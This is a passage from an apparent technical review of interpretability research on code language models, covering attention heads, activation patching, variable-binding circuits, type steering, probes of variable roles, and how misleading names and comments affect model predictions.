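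Masking the heads that were active at each step left Llama-3.1-8B unable to repeat the needle, while masking an equal number from the fixed list did much less harm. The comparison gives the step-by-step method an advantage, because that method picks heads after checking that they attended to the right token. Lin and colleagues tested only text, but their result is a good reason for studies of code to measure heads at the target token instead of taking them from a published list of retrieval heads.

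### Separating the request from the search

If the heads keep changing, the order of the steps may still be stable. Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, found such an order in 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided each prompt into a context, which contains the possible answers, and a request, which determines the right one. One of their tasks uses Python type hints. Here is a shortened version:

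```python
def calculate_area(rectangle: Rectangle) -> float: ...
def calculate_circumference(circle: Circle) -> float: ...

K = Rectangle(Point(2, 3), Point(6, 5))
P = Circle(Point(0, 0), 5)
print(calculate_area(
```

The signature of `calculate_area` asks for a rectangle, so the answer is `K`. Now take a second file in which the rectangle is `W`, the circle is `D`, and the last line calls `calculate_circumference`. Its answer is `D`. Variengien and Winsor patched the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, from one prompt into another. With the second file as the source and the first as the destination, the typical pattern would be:

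| Layer of the patch | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Early | `K` | The request has not yet reached the last position |
| Middle | `P` | The request for a circle meets the first file's variables |
| Late | `D` | The source run has already found its answer |

The middle row matters most because `P` isn't the right answer to either prompt. The patched state must contain something like "a variable that holds a circle" without the variable's name, and the later layers must then search the destination file for a variable that fits. Variengien and Winsor call this request-patching. In Pythia-2.8b, on questions about short stories, patches before layer 13 changed nothing, patches at layers 15 and 16 produced the mixed answer, and patches after layer 27 produced the source's answer.

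Variengien and Winsor tested 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was reliably right before patching. In 98 of them, the best patch gave the mixed answer at least 70% of the probability that the model normally assigns to a correct answer. The main exception was a plain induction task in large models. They suspect that these models process such a simple request and search for its answer in the same layers, so no single layer separates the two steps.

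The docstring circuit has the same two stages on a small scale. In layer 1, head 1.4 brings the name `size` to the last position, and in layer 3, heads 3.0 and 3.6 use it to search the signature.

The order of the stages varied less than the heads that carried them out. In Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor found heads that helped retrieve a story's city only if the city had a particular name, such as Cusco. This fits the finding that retrieval heads change from token to token. A researcher who averages over many prompts may therefore find the right layers but no consistent set of heads.

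The type-hint task does not establish where the request comes from. The function definitions were the same in every prompt, and a name like `calculate_circumference` already suggests a circle, so request-patching could work even if the model did not use the signature. Changing the hint from `Circle` to `Rectangle` while keeping the function's name would test whether the prediction relies on the signature.

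### A separate output for copying

In all these models, a copied name takes the same path to the output as any other prediction, through the final step that scores the whole vocabulary. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave copying its own output. Their added component compares the state at the last position with the state at every earlier position, much as an attention head does, and gives each position a weight *α*. A token's copy probability is the sum of the weights of all the positions where it occurs:

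```
P_copy(v) = sum of α(j) over all positions j that hold token v
λ         = c × (1 − s)
P(v)      = (1 − λ) × P_vocab(v) + λ × P_copy(v)
```

The ordinary output sets *c*, the probability initially assigned to copying. The copy component then sets *s*, the share of *c* that it returns to the ordinary output when nothing in the prompt is worth copying.

Suppose the current token is ` count` and the file already contains `count_words` twice. The two occurrences of `_words` get weights of 0.5 and 0.4, so the copy probability of `_words` is 0.9. If *c* is 0.75 and *s* is 0.2, then λ is 0.6. If the ordinary output gives `_words` a probability of 0.3, the final probability is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.66.

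Godey and Artzi trained models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters with and without the copy component. In the 1.7-billion-parameter models, they counted induction heads, defined as heads that gave at least 0.3 of their attention, on average, to the right token in a repeated random sequence. When the sequence was 128 tokens long in total, ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads and models with the copy component had 4. The models with the copy component also copied more accurately. Godey and Artzi conclude that the component takes over copying that ordinary models spread across many heads. The number of induction heads in a model therefore depends partly on how the model produces its output, and doesn't measure how well it copies.

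The results on code were mixed. In this table, MBPP is a set of short programming problems, like HumanEval, and the models attempted both after fine-tuning. The LongBench column shows code completion with long prompts, without fine-tuning. Each cell gives the ordinary model's score first:

| Attention in the 1.7B model | HumanEval | MBPP | LongBench code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20.4 → 21.1 | 16.9 → 17.5 | 15.4 → 18.6 |
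| Full and sliding-window layers | 19.8 → 22.1 | 19.0 → 17.4 | 17.4 → 25.6 |
| Sliding window of 256 tokens | 15.4 → 19.2 | 16.1 → 20.8 | 14.8 → 25.0 |

With full attention, the copy component helps solve at most about one more short problem in a hundred. The sliding-window model gained most, but the component also lets it use code outside its window, so its gain isn't due to better copying alone.

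The improvement may come mainly from how the copy component helps train the rest of the network, rather than from better copying. The copy-paste models also predicted tokens better when they hardly used the component. When Godey and Artzi stopped it from sending a training signal back into the rest of the network, most of the benefit disappeared. Models that read single bytes, with a vocabulary of only 257 symbols, gained nothing from the copy component. Godey and Artzi's explanation is that the ordinary output loses most of the training signal for a large vocabulary when compressing it into a much smaller vector, and the copy component gives that signal a second path.

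Such a model makes it easier to trace a prediction to earlier code, because the product of λ and *α* is the exact probability that each earlier position adds to the copied token. An ordinary attention weight doesn't give this amount. The product still doesn't explain why the model gives a position its weight. In the example above, the weight of 0.5 on `_words` could depend on the ` count` before it, on the surrounding call, or on both, and we could only tell which by changing one of them.

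## Tracking what a variable holds

An attention head can copy a variable's name without any information about its value, but the token after the name often depends on that value:

```python
current = set()
for word in words:
    current
```

The model should continue the last line with `.add`, the method that puts an item into a set. If the first line were `current = ""`, the model should continue with `+=`, which can append text to a string. An induction head would not help, because it would promote the ` =` that followed `current` on the first line. The model instead has to find the value after the equals sign and then predict a token that may not occur in the prompt.

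### Two heads that look up a type

Gao and colleagues gave this choice to one of their weight-sparse Python models and traced it to two attention heads:

1. In layer 4, at the token for the value (`set()` or `""`), head 73 attends to recent tokens and copies the name `current` from there. This position now holds both the value's type and the variable's name.
2. In layer 6, at the last `current`, head 26 uses the name as its query, finds the same name as a key at the value's position, and copies the type from there.

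The copied name labels the value, whereas in an induction head it would label the token right after the name. The later head also retrieves a type instead of raising the probability of the token it finds.

Gao and colleagues are less sure of this circuit than of the one for closing quotes. They call it partially interpretable and present the steps above as what they believe after inspecting it. OpenAI says such circuits are harder to explain completely, though partial explanations still predict what the model does. The channels involved have 100 connections to the rest of the network, compared with 41 in the quote circuit. Pruning gives causal evidence that the selected components are enough for the task, but what each one does is less certain.

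Every prompt in this version of the task used the name `current`, so the circuit never had to tell two names apart. Adding `other = ""` after `current = set()` would test whether it can. If head 26 matches names, the model should still predict `.add` after `current`. If the head just attends to a recent value, the new line should make `+=` more likely.

*Assign and Add* (2026) examines name matching directly, in a small transformer that reads variable assignments and adds two of the variables. In the first layer, each number attends to the variable just before it, and the final `=` attends to the names of the two variables to add. The second layer compares these copied names. Its weights give identical names a high score and different names a low one, so this model can match any name in its small vocabulary.

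### Following a chain of assignments

A variable can also get its value from another variable. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer to follow chains of such assignments. Here is a shortened program:

```text
b = 8
a = 3
q = b
c = a
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of `z`. The model has to go from `z` to `q`, from `q` to `b`, and from `b` to 8, in three steps, or hops. The other two lines are distractors. The actual programs had 16 assignments and a query, with one to four hops, and the model trained on nothing else. It had 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers.

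Accuracy rose in two jumps:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Predicts a digit, but usually the wrong one |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | Jumps to 56% | Tends to predict the number on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Rises from 56% to 99% | Follows the chain |

The second phase's shortcuts often work because a long chain usually starts near the top of the program. By the end of training, the model got more than 99.9% of new programs right. Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same three phases.

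To see how the number reaches the answer, Wu and colleagues changed it (for example, from 8 to another digit) and patched states from the changed program into the original. A patch counted as successful if the model then predicted the new digit. When the answer was not on the first two lines, the successful patches moved along the chain. In the example, they would start at `8`, then move to the `b` in `q = b`, the `q` in `z = q`, and finally the query.

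Patching single heads showed which ones move the number. Head 6.5 is mainly responsible for the first hop, heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 carry out the next two, and three heads in layer 11 move the number to the end of the prompt. Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third hops, which suggests the model stores values in a similar form at each point in the chain.

The label from the sparse circuit also appears here. At the right-hand side of an assignment, Wu and colleagues found 10 directions in the residual stream that encode the number and 26 that encode the name of the variable on the left. Swapping only the number directions between two programs changed the prediction as expected 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87% of the time. Because these swaps changed the prediction, the model relies on both the number and the name.

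However, in programs with four hops, the patches did not trace the number past the second position in the chain. The model also solved programs with up to 13 hops, as long as the answer was not on the first two lines. It has too few layers to do this by passing the number along one hop per layer. The patches trace only the number, so they could miss steps in which the model passes a name along instead. For example, if the model replaced "`z` is `q`" with "`z` is `b`", it would shorten the chain by one hop before the number moved.

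#### Does the model keep a table of variables?

A Python interpreter keeps a table of every variable's current value. Wu and colleagues looked for such a table in a language model by training linear probes at the end of each line of code. In the best layer, the probes identified the values of assigned variables only 30.9% of the time and the complete table 8.9% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model tracks only the assignments it needs.

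That can't be quite right for the early hops, because the states on the assignment lines can't depend on the query below them. The model must pass values along a chain before the query shows which chain matters, and it presumably does the same for the distractors. It may instead spread the table over the program, storing each value on the line that assigns it. A probe that reads only the ends of lines could miss most of the table.

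*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that models don't keep a running record in ordinary text either. They tend to gather the relevant statements when asked what a box contains after several changes.

#### What became of the shortcuts

The shortcut for line 2 faded as the general method developed, but the one for line 1 remained. In programs with the answer on line 1, an early layer still moved the number directly to the final colon. Throughout the rest of training, patching the colon at that layer changed the prediction more than 80% of the time. The general method overrides this shortcut when the answer is on another line.

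Keeping the shortcut causes some errors. Wu and colleagues tested the fully trained model on programs of 2 to 25 lines. When the answer was on line 2 or later, the model stayed accurate at almost every length. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, even though following the chain would still have worked. A model can therefore have a reliable way to look up a variable and still get an easy case wrong because a shortcut determines the answer instead.

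### Why the lookup might be learned late

Zhao and Du (2026) propose in *Syntax vs. Semantics* that common syntax slows a model's learning to track variables. Tokens such as `=` and `;` follow simple, frequent patterns, while the link between a variable and its definition differs from program to program. Early in training, updates that improve syntax are therefore much larger than those that improve variable tracking.

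Softmax then makes the problem worse. Suppose a head gives nearly all its attention to a syntactic token, although the useful information is at the variable's definition. If *s* is a token's attention score and *A* is its weight after softmax, then:

```
A(definition) ≈ e^( −[ s(syntax) − s(definition) ] )
size of the update to s(definition) ∝ A(definition)
```

With a gap of 5 points, the definition gets a weight of about 0.7%, and the update that would raise its score shrinks in proportion. Training therefore barely raises that score until the head's attention to syntax weakens. Zhao and Du argue that the link then forms quickly, which would explain why accuracy jumps after a long plateau.

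The theory rests on these assumptions:

- The loss curves much more steeply in the directions that matter for syntax than in those that matter for variables.
- One syntactic token dominates the head's attention.
- The irrelevant part of each token's embedding is random noise, unrelated to the error that training corrects.

Zhao and Du report measurements that support the first and third assumptions. But the first explains only why a model would be slower to learn to track variables. In the approximation they use, directions with different curvature don't affect one another, so the steepness of the syntax directions can't block that learning by itself. The blocking depends on the second assumption, which concerns a single head, so another head that hasn't fixed on syntax could still learn the link. Wu and colleagues saw something similar. Their model learned to follow chains in its later layers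 while the shortcut for line 1 stayed strong in an early layer.

The best evidence for the theory that competition from syntax delays variable tracking comes from training experiments on a small model with synthetic code. When Zhao and Du blocked the updates from syntactic tokens, or removed those tokens from the programs, the model learned to track variables sooner. Adding noise to the updates from variable names delayed learning. These experiments show that the effect can occur in a toy model, but the evidence from ordinary models is weaker. In Pythia-160M, updates increasingly pointed towards linking uses with definitions after about step 20,000, which fits the theory but doesn't show that syntax caused the delay.

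The theory also predicts that a model first learns to attend from one variable to the next in a chain, and only later to the value. Attention maps from Pythia-1.4B showed these links between neighbouring statements early in training for English sentences, but later and less clearly for code. Zhao and Du attribute the difference to the stronger syntax of code and the small amount of it in Pythia's training data, but attention maps can't distinguish between these two explanations.

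### Variable lookup in larger models

No study has traced a chain of assignments through a large pretrained model in this much detail. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies and colleagues, 2023) traced the retrieval of variable values in LLaMA-13B to nine attention heads and one feed-forward layer.

Zhao and Du looked for similar heads in two models by measuring attention from each use of a variable to its definition. They then masked the top eight and had the models fill in a missing variable name in real code, as in `return a + <VAR>`:

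| Model and language | All heads | Without the top eight | Without eight random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Python | 33.5% | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JavaScript | 30.4% | 27.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 89.0% | 85.3% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, JavaScript | 86.1% | 82.1% | 86.2% |

The selected heads matter more than random ones in every row, which is causal evidence that the models use them. The effect is small in the code model, Qwen, which lost only about 4 points. Either other heads compensated or the surrounding code was usually enough to predict the name.

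Zhao and Du also trained these heads to attend to definitions. On Python, this raised Qwen's accuracy to 90.9%, compared with 89.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. But a comparison method that sharpened attention without favouring definitions reached 90.3%, and across the table's four rows it achieved roughly 60% to 80% of the improvement. Much of the benefit may therefore come from sharper attention in general.

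### Restoring type predictions after misleading edits

In the first example, the model needs the type of `current` to choose between `.add` and `+=`. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) asked five models to fill in missing type annotations in Python or TypeScript. In `def is_palindrome(s: ...)`, for instance, a later line that calls `s.lower()` suggests that `s` is a string. The models had 1 billion to 7 billion parameters and included Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, CodeLlama Instruct 7B and two versions of StarCoderBase.

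Lucchetti and Guha started with real programs for which a model predicted the right type. They renamed variables and types or removed other type annotations until the prediction became wrong. None of these edits changed what the program does or the correct answer. In one Python file, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from `dict` to `Repository`, a type the model had made up, so the original prediction relied on the variable's name. Because Lucchetti and Guha kept only the edits that caused an error, their data doesn't show how often renaming a variable misleads these models.

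They then tested whether a model could still find the right type if they changed its internal state. They took the state just before the missing annotation in hundreds of original and edited programs, and averaged the difference at each layer:

```
steering vector = average of [ state(original) − state(edited) ]
```

Adding these vectors to five neighbouring layers corrected 50% to 60% of the errors in new TypeScript programs with mixed edits, and up to 80% when the edits only renamed types. The vectors worked best in the later middle layers of each model. Random vectors did much worse, and so did putting two solved examples in the prompt. Vectors from TypeScript programs worked almost as well on Python, and vice versa.

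The same vector corrected predictions for many types. Each test set had 100 programs, and no type was the answer in more than four of them, so the vector can't simply contain the answer. The model must get the specific type from the prompt or from its training. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a robust mechanism for predicting types, which the edited programs fail to activate but the vector does activate.

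The steering result is causal, but it doesn't establish that the models work out a variable's type from how it is used. Most of the models had probably seen the original files in training, so the vector might instead help a model recall a familiar file despite the changed names. Repeating the experiment with programs written after the models were trained would help distinguish these explanations. Steering also worked less well when the wrong type was merely imprecise, such as `any`, which accepts every value.

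### Types and roles that probes can read

Other studies look for information about variables inside a model without testing whether the model's predictions depend on that information. In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (2025) searched Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B for attention heads that link a variable's name to its declared type. Each model had heads that attended most to the type in every Python, Java and Go test program. Python and Go usually put the type after the name, so these heads presumably attend to the type from a later use of the variable.

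Probes could read the type from the residual stream at the variable's name, often even in a language they had not been trained on. A probe trained on Python, for example, was right on all the Java programs in two of the three models. North and colleagues then set the output of the heads to zero and tested the probes again. The table shows each probe's accuracy on its own language, before and after:

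| Probe | Llama 2 7B | GPT-J 6B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 100% → 55% | 100% → 30% | 100% → 44% |
| Java | 100% → 85% | 100% → 95% | 100% → 98% |
| Go | 100% → 40% | 100% → 85% | 100% → 91% |

This intervention shows that the heads affect what a probe can read, but North and colleagues didn't measure the models' own predictions, so it doesn't show that the heads affect the next token. The probes might also have failed because zeroing the heads produced unusual states. Retraining the probes on those states would have tested this. The results cover only types. The abstract also mentions function scope, the part of a program where a variable is visible, but the paper lists it as future work.

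#### What a variable is for

Two variables of the same type can have different jobs. One integer might count the steps of a loop while another keeps the largest number so far. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues studied eleven such roles in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026), taking them from research on how programmers understand code. A "stepper" goes through a predictable series of values, a "gatherer" accumulates a total, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value found so far. In the example file with `count_words`, `seen` is a "container".

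Vasson and colleagues automatically labelled the roles of variables in 126,926 source files and trained probes on five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Given one variable with a particular role and one without it, the probes would rank the first higher about 91% of the time. Giving the variables neutral names lowered this by less than 2 percentage points, so the probes didn't depend much on names like `total` or `max`.

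The result depended on where the probes read the model's state. Vasson and colleagues edited programs so that a variable lost its role, and tested whether a probe scored the original higher than the edited version. In one of the layers they tested, a probe at the variable's name in the key statement was right only 50% to 59% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A probe at the end of the statement was right 79% to 92% of the time. In `total = total + x`, the first `total` comes before the expression that makes it a gatherer, so the model's state at that point can't yet contain that information.

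Averaged over layers, the better probes ranked 81% to 88% of the edited pairs correctly, compared with 75% for a simple classifier that used only the characters of the code. But when used to detect whether the role was present, even these probes still marked it as present in 68% to 71% of the edited programs. They seem to respond partly to code that often surrounds a role.

The causal evidence is much weaker. In three Gemma models, Vasson and colleagues removed sparse autoencoder features associated with a role and had the models write short programs. The role disappeared in 244 of 387 cases, but only 21 of those programs passed their tests. Removing random features changed the role in a working program almost as often, and the difference was not statistically significant. Adding features gave no clear advantage either.

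The models may still use roles despite this result, since steering a whole program with one feature is a crude test. A more precise test would compare two prompts that both end in `return total`. The token ` /` is plausible next if `total` is a running sum, because the function may be computing an average, but much less likely if `total` holds the largest value. Patching states between the two prompts could then show whether information about the role affects the prediction.

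#### Reading the value itself

A variable's value is harder to study with probes than its type or role, because the right value is often visible in the code. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran real Python programs and trained probes on four code models to predict the final value of a variable. In three of the models, the probes were about three times as accurate as guessing among all the values in the data. But picking at random from the values in the prompt would be right about 31% of the time, and none of the probes was clearly better than that.

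Chen and colleagues found that probes could read an answer many layers before the model could use it. They also compared short programs that update variables in a loop with equivalent programs that write out every step. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, probes could read the answer from about the same layer in both versions, but the versions differed in how the answer then became usable to the remaining layers. For programs with two variables, they traced this difference to the late feed-forward layers.

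## When names and comments contradict the function body

Because a function's name, comments and body usually agree, researchers make them disagree to find out which of them a model uses. Here is a function that tests for even numbers, with two edited versions:

```python
def is_even(n): return n % 2 == 0   # consistent
def is_odd(n):  return n % 2 == 0   # misleading name
def is_even(n): return n % 2 == 1   # changed body
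```

Suppose the prompt leaves out these comments, calls the function with the number 4 and asks for the output:

| Version | Output the name suggests | Real output |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | `True` | `True` |
| Misleading name | `False` | `True` |
| Changed body | `True` | `False` |

If the model switches from `True` to `False` when only the name or only the body changes, it relied on the part that changed.

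### Forty-five conflicts in four models

Each of the 45 sets of functions that Abdelsalam and colleagues wrote has three versions like these. The misleading versions changed a comment or an identifier, and every edit affected only one or two places. They tested CodeLlama-7B-Python and the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. In one task, the models predicted a program's output. In the other, they wrote three test assertions for the function, which counted as correct if they held when the code ran. The table shows the share of correct answers:

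| Task and model | Consistent | Misleading cue | Changed body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, CodeLlama | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Output, Llama 3.1 | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Output, Mistral | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Output, Qwen2.5 | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |
| Tests, CodeLlama | about 81% | 49.6% | 37.1% |
| Tests, Llama 3.1 | 89.6% | 71.1% | 48.5% |
| Tests, Mistral | 77.8% | 50.7% | 34.1% |
| Tests, Qwen2.5 | 83.0% | 62.5% | 52.7% |

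Names or comments that contradicted the function body lowered the accuracy of output predictions by 39.7 percentage points on average. Many of the wrong answers matched what the name or comment suggested. These wrong answers often outnumbered the correct ones, and in the most extreme case they made up 49% of a model's answers.

Selecting pairs that misled at least one model probably raised these error rates. Some of the errors may also have been guesses. When the only possible outputs are `True` and `False`, any wrong answer matches the misleading name, whatever caused it. The models also made mistakes on 11% to 27% of the consistent programs.

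The test-writing task is less open to this objection because the models could choose their own inputs, and Abdelsalam and colleagues counted other wrong values separately. Between 18% and 42% of the assertions matched the misleading cue, while 9% to 23% matched neither the cue nor the code. Up to 15% were correct but could not reveal the conflict. For example, if a function named `double` actually squares its input, `assert double(2) == 4` still passes because doubling and squaring 2 both give 4.

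### From the edited word to the answer

Abdelsalam and colleagues then used activation patching to find out where the conflicting information was. They copied the residual stream between the consistent and conflicting versions, one layer and position at a time and in both directions. For the output task, they got these median recovery scores (the share of the gap between the two prompts that a patch closes):

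| Position of the patch | Layer with the strongest effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The edited name, comment or code | About 2 | 1.01 |
| Carrier tokens | About 10 to 11 | 0.52 |
| The last token before the answer | About 23 to 26 | 1.00 |

Qwen2.5 has 28 layers and the other models have 32. The two scores near 1 are expected, as in the patching map for `count_words`, so the carrier tokens' scores are the informative ones. Their median of 0.52 is somewhat inflated because a token counted as a carrier only if its recovery was at least 0.3.

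In one pair of prompts tested on Qwen2.5, the word "even" was changed to "odd" while the code still checked for even numbers. Patching at the edited word had the strongest effect in the early layers. In later layers, patching had a strong effect at the `0` in the code, and in the final layers it had a strong effect at the last token.

The `0` is a plausible carrier because it completes the test. After `n % 2 ==`, the code could still test for either even or odd numbers. At the `0`, the model's context includes both the misleading word and the complete test, so the model could store a short summary of what the function does there. At later tokens, it could then use this summary instead of processing the body again.

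The patch doesn't prove that the `0` holds such a summary. The state at that token might contain only a copy of the word "odd", and patching that copy could also change the answer. The information also doesn't always collect in one place. Abdelsalam and colleagues found 2,640 carriers in 720 patching runs. The median was one per run but the mean was 3.67, so the half with the most carriers must have averaged more than six per run.

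In the test-writing task, the prompt stopped just before the expected value, as in `assert compute(4) ==`. The information now passed through two groups of carriers, one in the original prompt and one in the model's own unfinished test. The first group had its strongest effect around layers 8 to 10, and the second around layers 11 to 13. Both groups had a median recovery of 0.54.

These experiments patched the whole residual stream, so they don't show which attention heads move the information, which later heads read the carrier, or how much of the information bypasses it. Abdelsalam and colleagues suggest path patching and removing single components as next steps. Their results narrow the search to a few tokens and layers, at least for short functions.

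### A feature for functions that add

Anthropic found evidence in 2024 that a function's body can affect how a model represents the function's name. Templeton (2026), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describes how a sparse autoencoder divided the internal states of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, into about a million features. One of them was active on the names of functions that add numbers. Here is a program like the ones used to test it:

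```python
def foo(a, b):
    return a + b

def bar(a, b):
    return foo(a, b)

bar(3, 4)
```

The feature activates on `bar` here because `bar` calls a function that adds. It would stay inactive if that function multiplied instead. The names `foo` and `bar` have nothing to do with addition, so this difference in activation must come from the function bodies. The difference must also appear at a later mention of `bar`, such as the call on the last line, because the `bar` in `def bar` comes before the body.

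The feature was also active at the end of the definitions of functions that perform addition, where the model has read the whole body. A token there could carry a summary of the function.

Two further tests suggest that the feature affects the model's answers. When Claude had to work out the result of code with an addition function, the feature was among the ten with the highest attribution scores. When the researchers forced it to be active on code without addition, Claude behaved as if the code computed a sum. This shows that forcing the feature changes Claude's behavior, but the feature may not have the same effects in normal use. Templeton acknowledges that the set of features is incomplete and that there is no rigorous way to check whether features capture what the model computes.

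The examples also don't show what happens when a name contradicts the function body, because their names are neutral. A function named `multiply` that returns `a + b` would be a useful next test. If the addition feature were active at the call but Claude still answered with the product, Claude would have represented the body correctly and followed the name anyway.

### Can the model work out the body at all?

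In the study by Abdelsalam and colleagues, a model can often solve the consistent functions from the name alone, so high accuracy on them doesn't show that it can work out what the body returns. When a model follows a misleading name, it may be ignoring the body or may be unable to calculate the result. A fourth version with a neutral name would help distinguish between these two explanations.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, report a case with exactly this comparison. They built a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's answers to real prompts and edits the prompts to find the cause. One prompt asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained this JavaScript function:

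```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`randomNum(10, 2)` picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so it returns a number from 2 to 11. The parameter names suggest a range, but `max` isn't the largest possible result. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, usually answering 2 to 9. With the parameters renamed `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Gemma could therefore work out the range from the body, but the original names usually led it to the wrong answer. The names `upper` and `lower` also caused the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` did not.

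This is one example, and the model was explaining code rather than predicting a single token. Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, provide broader evidence that difficulty matters too. They added misleading comments to short Python programs and asked 17 models for the output, either immediately or after reasoning step by step. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programs written by people for coding problems:

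| Prompt | Immediate answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| No comments | 67.8% | 92.1% |
| Misleading comments | 39.7% | 70.2% |
| Misleading comments, with an instruction to ignore them | 41.8% | 82.1% |

Telling the model to ignore comments hardly helped when it answered immediately, but recovered about half of the loss when it reasoned step by step. A likely reason is that a model that answers immediately has to do the whole calculation within its layers. When it reasons step by step, it can write down intermediate values and read them back, so it depends less on the comment as a shortcut.

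Extra reasoning doesn't always protect a model from a misleading comment. Lam and colleagues also wrote comments that gave a plausible but false hint about the answer. On LiveCodeBench, these comments lowered o3-mini's accuracy by 28 points at its highest reasoning setting and 20 points at its lowest. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than 1 point. In four of the 479 tasks, QwQ-32B wrote more than 32,000 tokens of reasoning. In the case Lam and colleagues traced in detail, it first found the right answer and then repeatedly reconsidered it because of the hint.

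### Neutral names and misleading names

In September 2026, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) published a larger study of what they call "lexical overemphasis", meaning that models give too much weight to the words in names. They compared original names with neutral placeholders, such as `func0` and `var0`, and with names from an unrelated function. In one experiment, a model received a signature and the first lines of a body and had to complete the function. The table shows the share of completions that passed all tests:

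| Names in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 62.2% | 86.2% | 88.2% |
| Neutral placeholders | 65.4% | 58.3% | 89.4% | 83.9% |
| From an unrelated function | 55.5% | 40.9% | 57.5% | 73.2% |

Neutral names lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and raised it slightly for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, while misleading names lowered it by 11 to 29 points. If the models had depended mainly on names to understand the code, neutral names should have lowered accuracy much more. The models seem to fail mainly because they give too much weight to misleading names. All four models are several generations old, so the exact numbers may not apply to current ones.

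The models' mistakes often matched the borrowed names. In one example, a function that computes a mean absolute deviation got the name `even_odd_count`. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed it with code that counts even and odd numbers, although the line above computed an average.

Shen and colleagues also asked the models to choose between two descriptions, one of the actual code and one of the function that the misleading names came from. With neutral names, three of the four models chose correctly about 99% of the time. With misleading names, those three fell to between 73% and 79%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 52%, close to chance. The code alone was enough for a correct choice in nearly every case, but the models often chose wrongly when the names were misleading.

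Names mattered much less when a few nearby lines clearly showed a variable's type. Shen and colleagues selected 317 such variables in Python code, including variables that receive a list. Giving them neutral or misleading names changed accuracy by −3.2 to +2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

#### Other reasons why renaming can hurt

A model can also do worse after renaming because the new names are hard to tell apart. *When Names Disappear* compares misleading names with lookalike names, such as long strings of similar characters. On programs from the ClassEval benchmark, misleading names lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy at predicting results from 90.0% to 88.8%, and lookalike names lowered it to 69.3%. Lookalike names probably make it harder to match each use of a variable to its definition.

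Original names can also help a model remember an answer instead of working it out. Another experiment in *When Names Disappear* changed the inputs of known programs so that the outputs changed too. Llama 4 Maverick gave the old output for nine LiveCodeBench programs with their original names, but only five with lookalike names and three with misleading ones. Some of the accuracy lost after renaming may therefore have come from memorised answers.

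#### Earlier experiments with renaming and missing bodies

Older studies found that the effect of names depends on the task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, replaced names with random strings and retrained GraphCodeBERT, a small model, on the altered code. Its score fell from 70.4% to 17.4% at finding the Java function that matched a description, but only from 94.9% to 86.8% at judging whether two Java functions did the same thing. Search has to connect English words with code, so losing the words in names lowers the score more.

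In the search task, the name in a function's definition mattered much more than the names of the functions it called. Replacing only the name in the definition lowered the score to 60.9%, while replacing only the called names lowered it to 69.8%. Shen and colleagues also found that function names mattered more than parameter or variable names when models summarised code, even though a function's name appeared only about once per piece of code.

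Haldar and Hockenmaier (2024), in *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization*, compared a wrong name with a missing body. They asked models to describe Python functions and measured how closely the wording matched a human description, using a score named BLEU:

| Change to the function | CodeT5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | 19.2 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
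| Name of another function | 11.3 | 15.7 | 19.5 | 21.2 |
| Body removed | 13.9 | 11.9 | 14.9 | 18.2 |

CodeT5, by far the smallest model, lost more accuracy from a wrong name than from a missing body. The larger models lost more from a missing body, so they must have used something in it, though perhaps only its words and not its logic. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried to check this by removing keywords, operators and punctuation while keeping the other words. Llama 2 70B scored 18.4 on this code, hardly better than without a body. Either the remaining words were of little use, or the model handled the broken code poorly.

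### Attempts to reduce the effect

Shen and colleagues tried to make models less dependent on names when summarising code. They showed the larger models examples of renamed code with correct answers, or told them to replace every name with a placeholder before answering. Both methods helped with misleading names in several cases, but neither restored performance to its level with the original names.

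They also trained three smaller models on code with neutral names. The scores measure how much wording a summary shares with a human description:

| Model and training data | Original names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, original code | 22.6 | 11.7 |
| CodeT5, neutral names | 20.9 | 15.0 |
| CodeT5, half of each | 22.7 | 12.3 |
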